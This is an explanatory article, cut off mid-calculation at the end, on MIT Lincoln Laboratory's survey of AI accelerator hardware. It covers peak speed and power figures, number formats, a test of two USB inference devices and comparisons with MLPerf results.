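# The Lincoln AI Computing Survey: how MIT Lincoln Laboratory has tracked AI accelerator hardware since 2018

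## AI accelerators and the two numbers the survey compares

The Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS, pronounced "lace") is an ongoing comparison of AI accelerators, the processors that companies build or adapt to run neural networks faster, or with less energy, than a general-purpose processor can. A small team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, began the survey in 2018 and has published six papers from it, the first in 2019 and the latest in 2025. *Supercomputing researchers document evolution of AI hardware* (Wahl, 2026), published on MIT's news site in October, gives the team's own account of the work. The survey's name first appeared in the fifth paper, *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2023), but the team now uses it for the whole series. For each device, the survey plots two numbers, peak performance and peak power.

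### The laboratory and its computing center

MIT operates Lincoln Laboratory, in Lexington, Massachusetts, for the US government under an Air Force contract, on which it makes neither profit nor loss. The laboratory was founded in 1951 to build the country's first air defense system, and about 4,500 people work there, according to MIT's short profile, *Lincoln Laboratory*. It is one of 42 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which government agencies sponsor and universities or other not-for-profit bodies run. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), 94% of its funding comes from the Department of War, the name the laboratory now uses for the Department of Defense.

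MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC may not manufacture products, compete with industry or work for commercial companies, according to the laboratory's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. The survey team therefore has no chip of its own to sell and no chip maker as a client. It does have a sponsor with particular needs. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) credits the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering with supporting the work. The data are also not independent of the vendors, since most of the survey's figures come from vendor announcements.

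The survey team works in the Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center (LLSC), which runs the laboratory's shared computers. Albert Reuther leads the survey, and Jeremy Kepner, a coauthor, heads the center. Thousands of researchers use the machines, which are in a data center in Holyoke, Massachusetts. The newest that MIT Lincoln Laboratory has described, TX-GAIN, has more than 600 Nvidia graphics processors and a peak of two "AI exaflops", or two quintillion operations per second. The survey team therefore also buys hardware that vendors advertise using the kind of peak figures it collects.

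### Why neural networks come down to multiplying and adding

A neural network is a stack of layers, and most layers do the same simple thing. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs:

output = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + … + (weight n × input n) + a constant

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which can be arranged in a table, or matrix, of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing all the outputs for one set of inputs means multiplying this matrix by a vector. If several sets of inputs are processed together, as a batch, the vector is replaced by a second matrix. Convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, also compute weighted sums, but they restrict each sum to a small window of the image and use the same weights at every position. The main steps of a transformer, the design behind large language models, are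 weighted sums too. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer as a series of matrix multiplications with simpler number-by-number steps in between.

Hardware computes such a sum one term at a time. With inputs 2, 3 and 1 and weights 0.5, −1 and 4, the processor starts from zero and adds 2 × 0.5 to get 1, then 3 × (−1) to get −2, then 1 × 4 to get 2. Each step is a fused multiply-add (FMA), a multiplication and an addition that the circuit carries out as a single operation. Vendors count each FMA as two operations, so a comparison between measured and advertised speeds will be off by a factor of two if the measurement counts it as one.

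Larger networks can need many more of these steps. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives counts for several well-known image classifiers. LeNet, an early network that read the digits on checks in cash machines, needs 341,000 multiply-adds per image. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, needs 724 million, and the later VGG-16 needs 15.5 billion. Networks also perform other operations, but these take much less computation. The first paper of the series, *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2019), identifies the fully connected and convolutional layers as the most computationally intensive and sets aside pooling, softmax and similar layers because they require little computation.

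Special hardware is worthwhile because the sums within a layer do not depend on one another, so a processor with thousands of multiply-add circuits can work on thousands of sums at once. Processors differ greatly in how many they can handle at the same time. A central processing unit (CPU) has relatively few cores but can run any program. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, applies the same instructions to many numbers at once. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) consists of logic blocks that the buyer can rewire after manufacture. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has fixed circuits designed for one narrow kind of task.

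### Training and inference

Training sets a neural network's weights. The computer runs labeled examples forward through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, then works backward through the layers and adjusts each weight a little. It repeats this many times. Inference runs each new input forward through the trained network once. Both consist mostly of multiply-adds, but training needs more per example because the backward pass requires two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Training also has to store every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

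Reuther and colleagues noted in 2019 that a processor for training can usually do inference well, but a processor for inference cannot always do training well. On the survey's plots, solid markers show devices that can do both, and hollow markers show devices that only do inference.

The team is interested mainly in inference, for military reasons. A network can train for days in a data center but may then have to run on an aircraft or a vehicle, where a link to the cloud may be insecure or missing. Sze and colleagues make the same point about civilian drones and self-driving cars, for which a remote computer brings too much delay and security risk. Electrical power is scarce on these machines, so the survey uses power as one of its two axes.

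### Number formats

A computer stores a weight such as 0.3718 as a pattern of bits, and the designer chooses how many bits to use. A floating-point format works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest hold a fraction, which gives the significant digits. An integer format holds only whole numbers, so the software stores a scale alongside them. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.3718 is stored as 37.

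| Format | Bits | How the bits divide | One-bit products in a multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 fraction | 576 |
| fp16 | 16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 fraction | 121 |
| bf16 | 16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 fraction | 64 |
| int8 | 8 | whole numbers from −128 to 127 | 64 |
| fp8 | 8 | 1 sign, then 4 exponent and 3 fraction, or 5 and 2 | 16 or 9 |
| fp4 | 4 | 1 sign, 2 exponent, 1 fraction | 4 |

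The last column is a rough guide to the size of the circuit. Long multiplication in binary multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so an 8-bit by 8-bit product involves 64 one-bit products. Floating-point hardware multiplies only the fractions, each with a leading 1 that the format leaves out, and adds the exponents, which takes little circuitry. For fp32, the multiplication involves 24 × 24, or 576, one-bit products. Halving the number of digits therefore shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size, leaving room on the chip for more multipliers. Each calculation also switches fewer transistors, which saves energy. Data movement becomes more efficient too, because four int8 values fit in the space of one fp32 value. *Bit Fusion* (2017), a research design, extends this idea with arithmetic units that can work on operands of 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits, depending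 on what each layer of the network needs.

Lower precision can reduce accuracy, and the team's view of how much precision a network needs has changed. In 2019 Reuther and colleagues considered it generally established that int4, int2 and int1 represent weights too coarsely and noticeably harm the output. By 2025 they were reporting favorable results, particularly for generative AI, from training in fp8 and even fp4, although training is more sensitive to low precision than inference. Four bits can therefore be enough, though fp4 differs from int4 in that its sixteen values are concentrated near zero, where most weights lie, rather than evenly spaced. The usual choices in the 2025 paper are more conservative, with int8 for inference and 16-bit floating point (fp16 or bf16) for training.

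Many chips mix number formats within a single multiply-add. The sum of thousands of small products can be too large for the input format or need more precision than it has, so the circuit keeps the running sum in a wider format. In the survey's notation, fp16.32 means multiplication in fp16 and addition in fp32.

One chip can therefore have several peak speeds, and a peak speed means little unless the reader knows the number format. For instance, the laboratory's announcement of TX-GAIN describes its two exaflops as floating-point operations but does not give their width, so the figure is hard to compare with another machine's. On the survey's plots, the shape of each marker shows the format. Where a vendor gives several figures, the team usually plots the one for int8 or 16-bit floating point, because most devices perform best at inference in those formats.

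### Peak performance

Peak performance is the most operations per second that a device could do if every arithmetic unit were busy on every tick of its clock. For units that complete one multiply-add per tick, the formula is

peak performance = number of units × 2 × clock rate

where the 2 stands for the multiplication and the addition. The usual unit is TOPS, trillions of operations per second; the survey's vertical axis is in billions, or GOPS.

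A chip from Centaur Technology, a designer of PC-compatible processors, makes a clean example. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends*, describe it as eight ordinary processor cores with an AI unit beside them. The AI unit has 4,096 lanes, each one byte wide, and all of them carry out the same instruction on their own piece of data. A byte is eight bits, so each lane handles one int8 value. The clock runs at 2.5 GHz, or 2.5 billion ticks per second:

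4,096 × 2 × 2,500,000,000 = 20,480,000,000,000 operations per second

That is 20.48 TOPS, and the figure in the 2021 paper is 20. WikiChip Fuse's *Centaur New x86 Server Processor Packs an AI Punch*, written after talks with the chip's designers, supports the inputs to this calculation. It gives the unit's width as 32,768 bits (4,096 bytes) and reports that the whole chip runs at 2.5 GHz and that operations across the full width can finish in one clock cycle. With 16-bit numbers, the same width holds only 2,048 values, which by itself would halve the speed. Reuther and colleagues say the unit is slower in int16 and fp16 but don't say by how much.

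At 20.48 TOPS, the chip could run VGG-16 on at most about 660 images per second, since each image takes 15.5 billion multiply-adds, or 31 billion operations. No real program would reach that rate, because the lanes would have to receive fresh data on every tick. The chip's internal memory can deliver 20.5 trillion bytes per second, but its connection to main memory carries 102.4 billion, two hundred times less. The formula leaves out data movement and covers only how much arithmetic the chip is built to do, so anyone can calculate the result from a data sheet without touching the device.

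### Peak power, and what exactly draws it

Peak power is the most electrical power, in watts, that a device is stated to draw. Dividing peak performance by peak power gives operations per watt, the usual measure of efficiency. A watt is one joule per second, so the seconds cancel and the result is operations per joule. A device at 1 TOPS per watt uses a trillionth of a joule for each operation. Both axes of the survey's plot are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the value by ten. Devices with the same efficiency therefore lie on one straight diagonal line, and a reader can easily see which devices are above the line for 1 TOPS per watt.

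The difficulty is deciding which hardware the power figure should cover. A bare chip draws power only for its own circuits. A card, the board that plugs into a server, adds memory and power conversion, and a complete system adds host processors, networking and cooling. The survey calls these form factors and marks chips in blue, cards in orange and systems in green. The 2019 survey lists IBM's TrueNorth, a research chip modeled on nerve cells, both as a chip that draws at most 0.275 watts and as a system that draws 44 watts, 160 times as much. A vendor who quotes power for the chip alone will therefore look more efficient than a rival who quotes it for the card, even if the chip is no better. Form factor also limits how much power an accelerator can draw. In 2019 a standard plug-in card could draw no more than 300 watts, whereas the CS-2, a system that Cerebras built around a single chip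 the size of a silicon wafer, draws up to 23,000 watts.

Reuther and colleagues justify using peak figures by arguing that these work best for sorting devices by use. The 2025 paper has five groups: very low power (chips that listen for a spoken wake word, for example), embedded devices such as cameras and small drones, autonomous vehicles and robots, data center chips and cards, and data center systems. The argument is good for that purpose because the devices run from under a watt to many thousands of watts, so a chip that reaches only a third of its peak in practice will still land in the right group. It is much weaker for comparing two devices with similar figures in the same group, since an error of that size could easily reverse their order.

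The method also depends on vendors publishing both numbers, and some publish only one. The team left Centaur's chip off the 2021 plot because the company had not released a power figure. The chip's speed was known, but the only estimate of its power was an outside prediction of less than 85 watts.

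## 2018 and 2019: the first survey and a test of two small devices

The survey started with questions from the laboratory's government sponsors. In an account by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Reuther recalls that around 2018 many more AI accelerators were appearing in research papers and commercial announcements, and sponsors began asking the team about them. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a guide to AI systems for US defense and intelligence agencies, included an early version of the plot with data as of December 2018. The first paper on the survey itself followed later in 2019.

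### The case for specialized chips

The team thought so many chips were appearing because general-purpose processors were no longer improving fast enough to meet demand. For decades, a buyer who wanted more speed could wait for the next one. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so a chip could hold more of them without running hotter. In the 2019 paper, Reuther and colleagues wrote that Moore's law had ended, and with it Dennard scaling and the steady growth in clock speeds, core counts and operations per joule. Gadepally and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation needed to train popular neural networks was growing about tenfold a year. The remaining way to gain speed was specialization, in which a designer gives up some flexibility for circuits that do one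 common operation very well.

The claim about Moore's law was too strong. In its 2022 paper, the team credits smaller, denser transistors with part of the later gains in speed. But the case for specialization only requires that general-purpose processors improve more slowly than demand grows. The possible gain from specialization was also large. Nvidia's V100, a data center GPU, has a peak of 15.7 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 125 trillion when it multiplies in 16 bits and adds in 32.

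### How the team built the plot

The team used only public speed and power figures, from research papers, the trade press and companies' own benchmarks. Its members could also get information privately, including from startups that had not yet announced a product, but they left it out until the company published it. The 2019 paper uses data as of May of that year. It also names 14 other projects, such as Amazon's Inferentia and Intel's Loihi, that are not on the plot because they had no published speed and power figures.

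The laboratory counts 57 accelerators in the first paper. The plot has 57 labels, but some chips have several, so the count is closer to the number of results than the number of products. Intel's Arria 10 GX1150, an FPGA, has five labels for different designs and number formats. A small Xilinx FPGA has three, and a chip from the Chinese company Cambricon has two. The team excluded clusters of computers, so the largest entries are single servers.

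The team's data page, *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*, lists the V100, for example, at 125,000 GOPS and 300 watts. Its marker is therefore at 300 on the horizontal axis and 125,000 on the vertical axis. The marker is orange because the V100 is a card, and solid because it can train networks as well as run them. Its shape stands for fp16.32. Dividing the speed by the power gives 417 GOPS per watt.

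The diagonal lines of equal efficiency save the reader this division. They are straight because speed is efficiency times power, so that

log(speed) = log(power) + log(efficiency)

and a higher efficiency moves the line up without tilting it. The slides that Reuther and colleagues presented at a conference in September 2019 have three of these lines, for 100 GOPS, 1 TOPS and 10 TOPS per watt. At 300 watts, the 100 GOPS line is at 30,000 GOPS and the 1 TOPS line is at 300,000, so the V100 is between them.

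Cambricon's MLU-100 chip is above the 1 TOPS per watt line in int8 and below it in fp16. In int8 it reaches 166,000 GOPS at 110 watts, or 1.5 TOPS per watt. In fp16 it runs at half that speed on the same power, or about 0.76 TOPS per watt.

### Points that were not peaks

Some companies published only how many images per second their device processed with a particular neural network. The team multiplied these figures by the number of operations the network needs per image to get operations per second. The result is the device's speed on one task, which will be lower than its peak. The speeds for Nvidia's Jetson TX1 and TX2, small computers for robots and drones, come from running GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on batches of 128 images. The speed for the C2, a card from the British startup Graphcore, comes from training another classifier, ResNet-50, and its power is the team's estimate,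 based on what a typical card draws.

Mixing measured and peak speeds could badly mislead a reader. The 2019 plot shows the C2 at 5,000 GOPS and 300 watts, or 17 GOPS per watt, which makes it look 25 times less efficient than the V100. The team then replaced the measured speed with a peak speed. The 2020 data in *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* list the same card at 250,000 GOPS and the same power, which makes it twice as efficient as the V100.

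At least one point looks like a plain error. Intel's own design for the Arria 10 GX1150 is plotted at 283,000 GOPS, while four research designs on the same FPGA reach between 645 and 1,790. Reuther and colleagues say Intel's figure is based on 900 images per second on GoogLeNet. That network needs about 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, so 900 images per second comes to less than 3,000 GOPS, about a hundredth of the plotted value.

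### Six groups of devices

The 2019 paper sorts the devices into six groups. The examples below use figures from the team's data page, and the last column shows speed divided by power.

| Group | Example | GOPS | Watts | GOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low power and research chips | PuDianNao, a Chinese research chip | 1,060 | 0.596 | 1,779 |
| Smartphone processors | Apple A12 | 624 | 5.5 | 113 |
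| Embedded chips and systems | Nvidia Jetson Xavier | 10,000 | 30 | 333 |
| FPGAs | Xilinx ZCU102 | 2,940 | 23.6 | 125 |
| Data center chips and cards | Nvidia V100 | 125,000 | 300 | 417 |
| Data center systems | Nvidia DGX-2 | 1,920,000 | 10,000 | 192 |

The DGX-2 contains sixteen V100 cards but is less than half as efficient as a single card. The cards use 300 watts each, or 4,800 of the server's 10,000 watts, and its other parts use the rest.

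Most of the groups are defined by a range of power and use, but the FPGA group is defined by hardware type and overlaps in power with the embedded systems. The FPGA group's main entries are 12 academic results that the team picked from an earlier survey by other researchers. The smartphone speeds come from AImark, an app that times image classifiers on a phone. A year later, *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2020) dropped the smartphone chips and most of the FPGA results.

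### What the first plot showed

Much of the recent effort had gone into processors that draw between 10 and 300 watts. The upper limit is that of a standard plug-in card. Speed varied widely within this range, depending on the chip's design, its number format and whether it was meant for training.

Most devices fell short of 1 TOPS per watt. Seven of the plotted points in the team's data exceed it, though the highest are not always the best supported. The seven include PuDianNao, the int8 figure for Cambricon's chip, Baidu's Kunlun and the faulty Arria figure. The highest by far, at 11 TOPS per watt, belongs to AIStorm, a startup that said it did part of the arithmetic with analog circuits next to the sensor.

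The best-known finding was that every device below 100 watts could only do inference. The training device with the lowest power, Baidu's Kunlun, used exactly 100 watts. Reuther and colleagues suggested that few customers may have wanted to train networks at low power, whereas phones, drones and cars all need low-power inference. Alternatively, they wrote, a chip that trained on less than 100 watts might have had to give up too much speed or accuracy. In 2020 they reported that the pattern still held, with one exception based on simulations, and added that training needs floating-point circuits, which use more power.

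The first explanation fits the data better. Nvidia's 30-watt Jetson Xavier already did fp16 arithmetic, and its GPU belongs to the same generation as the V100, which customers bought for training. A 30-watt device can also train a network, though slowly. The 100-watt line is best read as a description of what companies were selling in 2019, not as a physical limit, though it is still useful to buyers.

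### The test of two small devices

Gadepally and colleagues had warned that a vendor's published speed may come from a task that suits its hardware especially well, and advised testing devices on the work they will actually do. The 2019 paper includes such a test. The team chose low-power devices with military equipment in mind. It also cited Amazon Web Services' claim that customers spend nine dollars on inference for every dollar on training, though Amazon said this while announcing its own inference chip.

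Google's Edge TPU is a small chip related to the ones in Google's data centers. Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 (NCS2) contains a vision processor, the Movidius Myriad X. The NCS2 went on sale in late 2018 and the Edge TPU in early 2019, and both only do inference. The team connected them to a desktop computer and measured their power with a USB multimeter. The devices found and labeled objects in photographs using a detector built on MobileNet, a family of networks small enough for phones. As a baseline, the team ran the detector on the desktop's own processor, an Intel Core i9-9900K, once with SSE4 instructions and once with AVX2. Both instruction sets apply one operation to several numbers at once.

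| Device | MobileNet version | GOPS, reported / measured | Watts, reported / measured | GOPS per watt, reported / measured | Seconds to load the network | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge TPU | v1 | 58.5 / 47.4 | 2.0 / 0.85 | 29.3 / 55.8 | 3.66 | 27.4 |
| NCS2 | v2 | 160 / 8.29 | 2.0 / 1.35 | 80.0 / 6.14 | 5.32 | 96.4 |
| i9, SSE4 | v2 | – / 38.4 | 205 / – | – | 0.36 | 19.6 |
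| i9, AVX2 | v2 | – / 40.9 | 205 / – | – | 0.36 | 20.8 |

According to the reported figures, the NCS2 should have been 2.7 times as fast as the Edge TPU at the same power, but in the test the Edge TPU was 5.7 times as fast. The Edge TPU reached 81% of its reported speed on 43% of its reported power, so it was nearly twice as efficient as reported. The NCS2 reached 5% of its reported speed on 68% of its reported power, so it was a thirteenth as efficient as reported.

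The Edge TPU took about 35% longer per image than the i9, but it ran a network that needs more arithmetic and drew less than a watt. The i9's reported power is 205 watts, although the team did not measure its draw during the test. The i9 is also more powerful than the processors usually found in embedded equipment. Reuther and colleagues compared it with rugged single-board computers that draw at most 70 watts for the whole system. They described the NCS2 as "somewhat slower" than the others, which understates the difference, since it took nearly five times as long as the i9.

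### What the reported speeds meant

The Edge TPU's 81% is much less impressive than it looks, because 58.5 GOPS is not its peak. The evidence is in the operation counts. *MobileNetV2* (2018), the paper that introduced the second version of the network, gives 1.3 billion multiply-adds per image for a v1 detector and 0.8 billion for a v2 detector. Dividing these by the measured times reproduces the survey's speeds:

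1.3 billion ÷ 0.0274 seconds = 47.4 billion per second

0.8 billion ÷ 0.0964 seconds = 8.3 billion per second

The team therefore counted each multiply-add as one operation, whereas vendors usually count two. By the vendors' convention, the measured speeds would be about 95 and 17 GOPS. (The same division suggests that the two i9 speeds are in each other's columns, but they differ by only 6%.)

The 58.5 figure probably comes from Google's launch publicity. According to insideHPC's *Announcing Google’s New TPU Dev Board for Machine Learning on the Edge*, Google advertised that the chip could run MobileNet v2 on more than 100 images per second. A larger version of that network needs 585 million multiply-adds per image, or 58.5 billion per second at 100 images per second. The chip's actual peak is far higher, at 4 TOPS in int8 at 2 watts, according to the *USB Accelerator datasheet* from Coral,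 the Google brand that sells the chip. The team used this figure, 4,000 GOPS, in its 2020 data.

Intel's figure has a similar problem. The survey's plot shows the Myriad X at 1,000 GOPS, but the test table lists 160 for the stick that contains it, and the paper does not explain the difference. With each multiply-add counted as two operations, the Edge TPU reached 2.4% of its 4,000 GOPS peak and the NCS2 reached 1.7% of its 1,000 GOPS peak. Google's figure seemed reliable and Intel's seemed inflated because of what the team chose as the reported speed for each device.

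### How far to trust the measurements

The two devices ran different versions of MobileNet, and the Edge TPU's version needs 1.6 times as much arithmetic per image, so comparing them by operations per second favors the Edge TPU. Users mostly care how long an image takes, and the Edge TPU was 3.5 times as fast per image. Multiplying power by time gives the energy per image, about 23 millijoules for the Edge TPU and 130 for the NCS2. The Edge TPU's advantage is therefore a factor of 5.6 in energy per image, compared with 9.1 in operations per watt.

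Both devices also accepted only one image at a time, and the software reloaded the whole network for every image. The measured speeds exclude this loading time. Including it would slow the Edge TPU from 36 images per second to one every 3.7 seconds. Reuther and colleagues thought the makers had imposed these limits because the devices were development products, and expected a real embedded system not to have them. Google's datasheet supports this at least for reloading, since it lists almost 400 images per second on MobileNet v2.

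The host computer also affects speed. The team ran its tests inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that adds a layer of software between the program and the USB port. Coral's *Edge TPU performance benchmarks* lists 6.5 milliseconds for a MobileNet v1 detector over a USB 3.0 connection, about a quarter of the time the Lincoln team measured. Google's test used images 224 pixels square, while the count of 1.3 billion multiply-adds is for images 320 pixels square, which have about twice as many pixels. Image size could therefore explain roughly half of the gap. Google also timed only the network, not the image preparation. The connection alone can have a large effect. In *The Big Benchmarking Roundup*, a Coral device ran about three times as fast on a Raspberry Pi 4 with USB 3 as on an older Raspberry Pi with USB 2.

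Libutti, Igual and colleagues (2020) reached much the same ranking in a better-controlled test, reported in *Benchmarking Performance and Power of USB Accelerators for Inference with MLPerf*. They ran the same network, MobileNet v1, on both devices, using an ordinary Linux server and USB 3.0. On single images, the Edge TPU was 3.2 times as fast as the NCS2 at its standard clock speed and 3.7 times as fast at its maximum, and the Lincoln team's ratio of 3.5 falls between the two. With large batches, the Edge TPU was 4.5 to 7 times as fast, so testing one image at a time had, if anything, understated its advantage. Libutti and colleagues also found the Edge TPU about six times as efficient at the standard clock speed, close to the 5.6 that the Lincoln figures imply per image.

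The power readings agree less well. Libutti and colleagues measured about 1 watt for an idle Edge TPU and 1.5 watts for an idle NCS2, more than the Lincoln team measured during its test. A device should not draw less power when it is working, so the two setups must have differed in hardware, settings or meters. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single speed or power figure in the table.

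Besides speed and power, a buyer would want to know how accurate a device is and which networks it can run. The Lincoln test did not measure accuracy. Libutti and colleagues found the NCS2, which they ran in 16-bit floating point, more accurate than the Edge TPU, which runs networks in int8. *Edge Devices Inference Performance Comparison* (2023) tested four small devices and again found Google's the fastest on average, but Intel's stick could run the widest range of networks.

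Reuther and colleagues planned to add Nvidia's Jetson Xavier, and perhaps the smaller Jetson Nano, in time for the September conference. Their slides from that conference still compare only the Edge TPU, the NCS2 and the i9.

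## 2020 and 2021: commercial chips, and peak speed checked against measured speed

For the 2020 paper, with data as of June, the team went back to collecting published figures and focused on hardware that the laboratory's sponsors could put into their own equipment. The 2021 paper, with data as of July, compared some of the peak speeds with measured ones for the first time. The team did not repeat its device test for either paper.

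### What the team removed

Reuther and colleagues dropped smartphone chips in 2020 because nobody could use them in another device without significant re-engineering. The accelerator in Apple's A12, for example, is one part of a phone's main processor. The team also dropped most of the FPGA results, keeping only products that users could reprogram to some extent, such as Microsoft's Brainwave and Intel's Arria, so the faulty Arria figure of 283,000 GOPS stayed on the plot.

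The survey kept research chips a year longer. In 2020 the team described them as demonstrations of what is possible, often meant to catch the industry's attention or attract venture funding. In 2021 Reuther and colleagues left out those that had not reached commercial production, including MIT's Eyeriss and the DianNao family from China. The chips removed included PuDianNao, one of the few devices above 1 TOPS per watt in 2019.

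The rule made the survey more useful to buyers, but the team applied it loosely. The 2021 list still includes IBM's TrueNorth, which the 2020 paper calls a research chip, and a chip from the startup Cornami whose 2020 figures came from simulations. Buyers therefore can't assume that they could order every device on the 2021 plot.

### Five groups instead of six

After dropping the smartphone and FPGA groups, the team added one for cars, larger drones and robots. All five groups are now based on what a device is for, which removes the overlap between the FPGA group and the others. The examples below use the 2020 figures in *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*.

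| Group | Example | GOPS | Watts | GOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low power | Syntiant NDP101, which listens for the wake word in Amazon's Alexa products | 200 | 0.01 | 20,000 |
| Embedded | Bitmain BM1880, for video surveillance | 1,000 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Autonomous | Tesla Full Self-Driving Computer | 72,000 | 72 | 1,000 |
| Data center chips and cards | Nvidia A100 | 312,000 | 400 | 780 |
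| Data center systems | Nvidia DGX-A100 | 5,000,000 | 6,500 | 769 |

The speed plotted for the DGX-A100 in the last row, 5 million GOPS, is probably too high. The server contains eight A100 cards, which together supply about 2.5 million GOPS. Nvidia's figure most likely assumes that half of a network's weights are zero and that the cards can skip them. Without that assumption, the server reaches 384 GOPS per watt, about half the efficiency of a single card. The older DGX-2 showed a similar gap.

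### Chips that imitate nerves or compute with light

The 2020 paper covers unconventional designs at length. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Their circuits send each other short pulses, called spikes, instead of computing every sum in a neural network layer. Intel had connected 768 of its Loihi chips to simulate 100 million neurons, and a startup called Koniku was building a coprocessor from living neurons. Photonic chips do part of their arithmetic with light, and the team named seven companies, including Intel, that had announced work on them.

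The plot included very few of these chips because their makers had not published both peak speed and peak power. Eta Compute had demonstrated a spiking chip but released a more conventional one after deciding that the spiking technology was not ready for sale. In 2021 the team paused most of its coverage of both kinds. New products had come out, but their makers still had not published both figures. Peak speed is also an awkward measure for a spiking chip, since its workload depends on how many spikes the input triggers.

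### Analog in-memory computing

Analog in-memory chips did appear on the plot. An ordinary processor fetches each weight from memory before multiplying by it, which takes time and energy. The startup Mythic's chip instead multiplies inside the memory. It stores weights in flash memory, the kind used in USB sticks, and uses the memory cells as adjustable resistors.

The method relies on two laws of electricity. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. If the chip sets the conductance to match a weight and the voltage to match an input, the current is their product. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the wire carries

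total current = (voltage 1 × conductance 1) + (voltage 2 × conductance 2) + … + (voltage n × conductance n)

This is the weighted sum that a neural network computes. Because a conductance cannot be negative, designers commonly put negative weights on a second wire and subtract its current. With inputs 2, 3 and 1 and weights 0.5, −1 and 4, the positive wire carries 1 + 4 = 5 units of current and the negative wire carries 3, so the result is 2. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer, but here all the multiplications happen at once and the weights stay in the memory.

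The answer is only approximate, because electrical noise, temperature and small differences between cells all change the current. The chip also needs circuits to convert digital inputs into voltages and to convert the resulting currents back into digital numbers, and these circuits use power. The survey's plot lists Mythic's number format as "analog".

The 2020 data list Mythic's chip at 3,600 GOPS and 2 watts. That is exactly the speed needed to process 900 images per second on ResNet-50, at 4 billion multiply-adds per image. The 2022 figures in *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* list Mythic's M1108 chip at 35,000 GOPS and 4 watts, although no published test showed the chip getting faster and the 2021 paper still gives its speed as 900 images per second. The team probably plotted a measured speed first and later replaced it with a peak, as it had done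 with Graphcore's card. In 2020, it openly used ResNet-50 speeds for two other devices, the Hailo-8 and Alibaba's Hanguang 800, because their makers had published no peaks.

### The 100-watt line

In 2020 the team noted one exception to the 100-watt pattern, Cornami's chip, which was listed at 419,000 GOPS in fp16 on 30 watts. That is 14 TOPS per watt, 18 times the efficiency of Nvidia's A100. Cornami had built a prototype on an FPGA but had not yet sent a chip design to be manufactured.

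Nvidia's T4 card was a more convincing exception because it was a real product that could train networks below the line. Reuther and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was mainly for inference but could also be used for training. The card was already on the plot, but in the wrong place, because the team's data put it at 150 watts, while a specification table from TechSpot gives 70.

The team's explanation, that training needs floating-point circuits that use a lot of power, does not fit its own list of chips very well either. GreenWaves' GAP9, a chip for battery-powered sensors and wearables, handles 32-bit floating point on a fraction of a watt. These examples strengthen the case that the 100-watt line reflected what companies chose to sell.

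In 2021 the team noticed that several inference products now drew more than 100 watts, including the Goya card from Intel's subsidiary Habana Labs, Nvidia's A10 and A40, Alibaba's Hanguang 800 and a card from the startup Groq. Reuther and colleagues took this to mean that the power budgets of autonomous vehicles and drones had risen past 100 watts, and that the new products were meant for both vehicles and data centers.

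These products are weak evidence for that reading. In the 2020 data, Goya already drew 150 watts, Alibaba's card 157 and Groq's 300, and the 2020 paper classed all three as data center hardware. The 2021 paper describes the A10 and A40 as data center cards too. A simpler explanation is that cloud companies wanted faster inference and had the electricity for it. Vehicle power budgets may well have been rising too. The 2022 data include Nvidia's DRIVE AGX L5, a computer for self-driving cars that draws 800 watts, compared with 72 for Tesla's.

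In 2020 the team saw companies publishing peak speeds in an even wider variety of number formats than before, although most inference chips now had an int8 figure. By 2021 it considered int8 the default for inference in embedded devices, vehicles and data centers, and a number of chips also offered fp16 or bf16.

### MLPerf and measured speeds

By 2021 more companies were publishing measured speeds, some through MLPerf, a set of standard tests managed by the engineering consortium MLCommons. Cutress (2021), in *MLPerf Inference v1.0*, counted about 2,000 results in the April 2021 release, covering six tasks: classifying images, detecting objects, segmenting medical scans, recognizing speech, processing language and making recommendations. Companies run the tests on their own hardware and submit the results. They must all use the same reference networks in the "closed" category but can make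 changes in the "open" category.

The result also depends on how the images arrive. Dell Technologies' *Introduction to MLPerf™ Inference v1.0 Performance with Dell EMC Servers* explains that in the offline scenario the test software sends all the images at once, and the device can return answers in any order. The score is images per second. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, as they would from users of a website. MLPerf chose ResNet-50 for the heavier of its image classification tests because, according to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), companies base more performance claims on it than on any other network.

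The Lincoln team concentrated on images per second and left aside the delay for each image. It reasoned that military sensors usually deliver images in a steady stream, so keeping up with the stream matters most. It then calculated what share of its peak each device had reached:

utilization = images per second × operations per image ÷ peak performance

For the number of operations per image, the team used an online table by the researcher Samuel Albanie. In MLPerf, Nvidia's A100 processed 38,010 images per second on ResNet-50. At 4 billion operations per image, this gives

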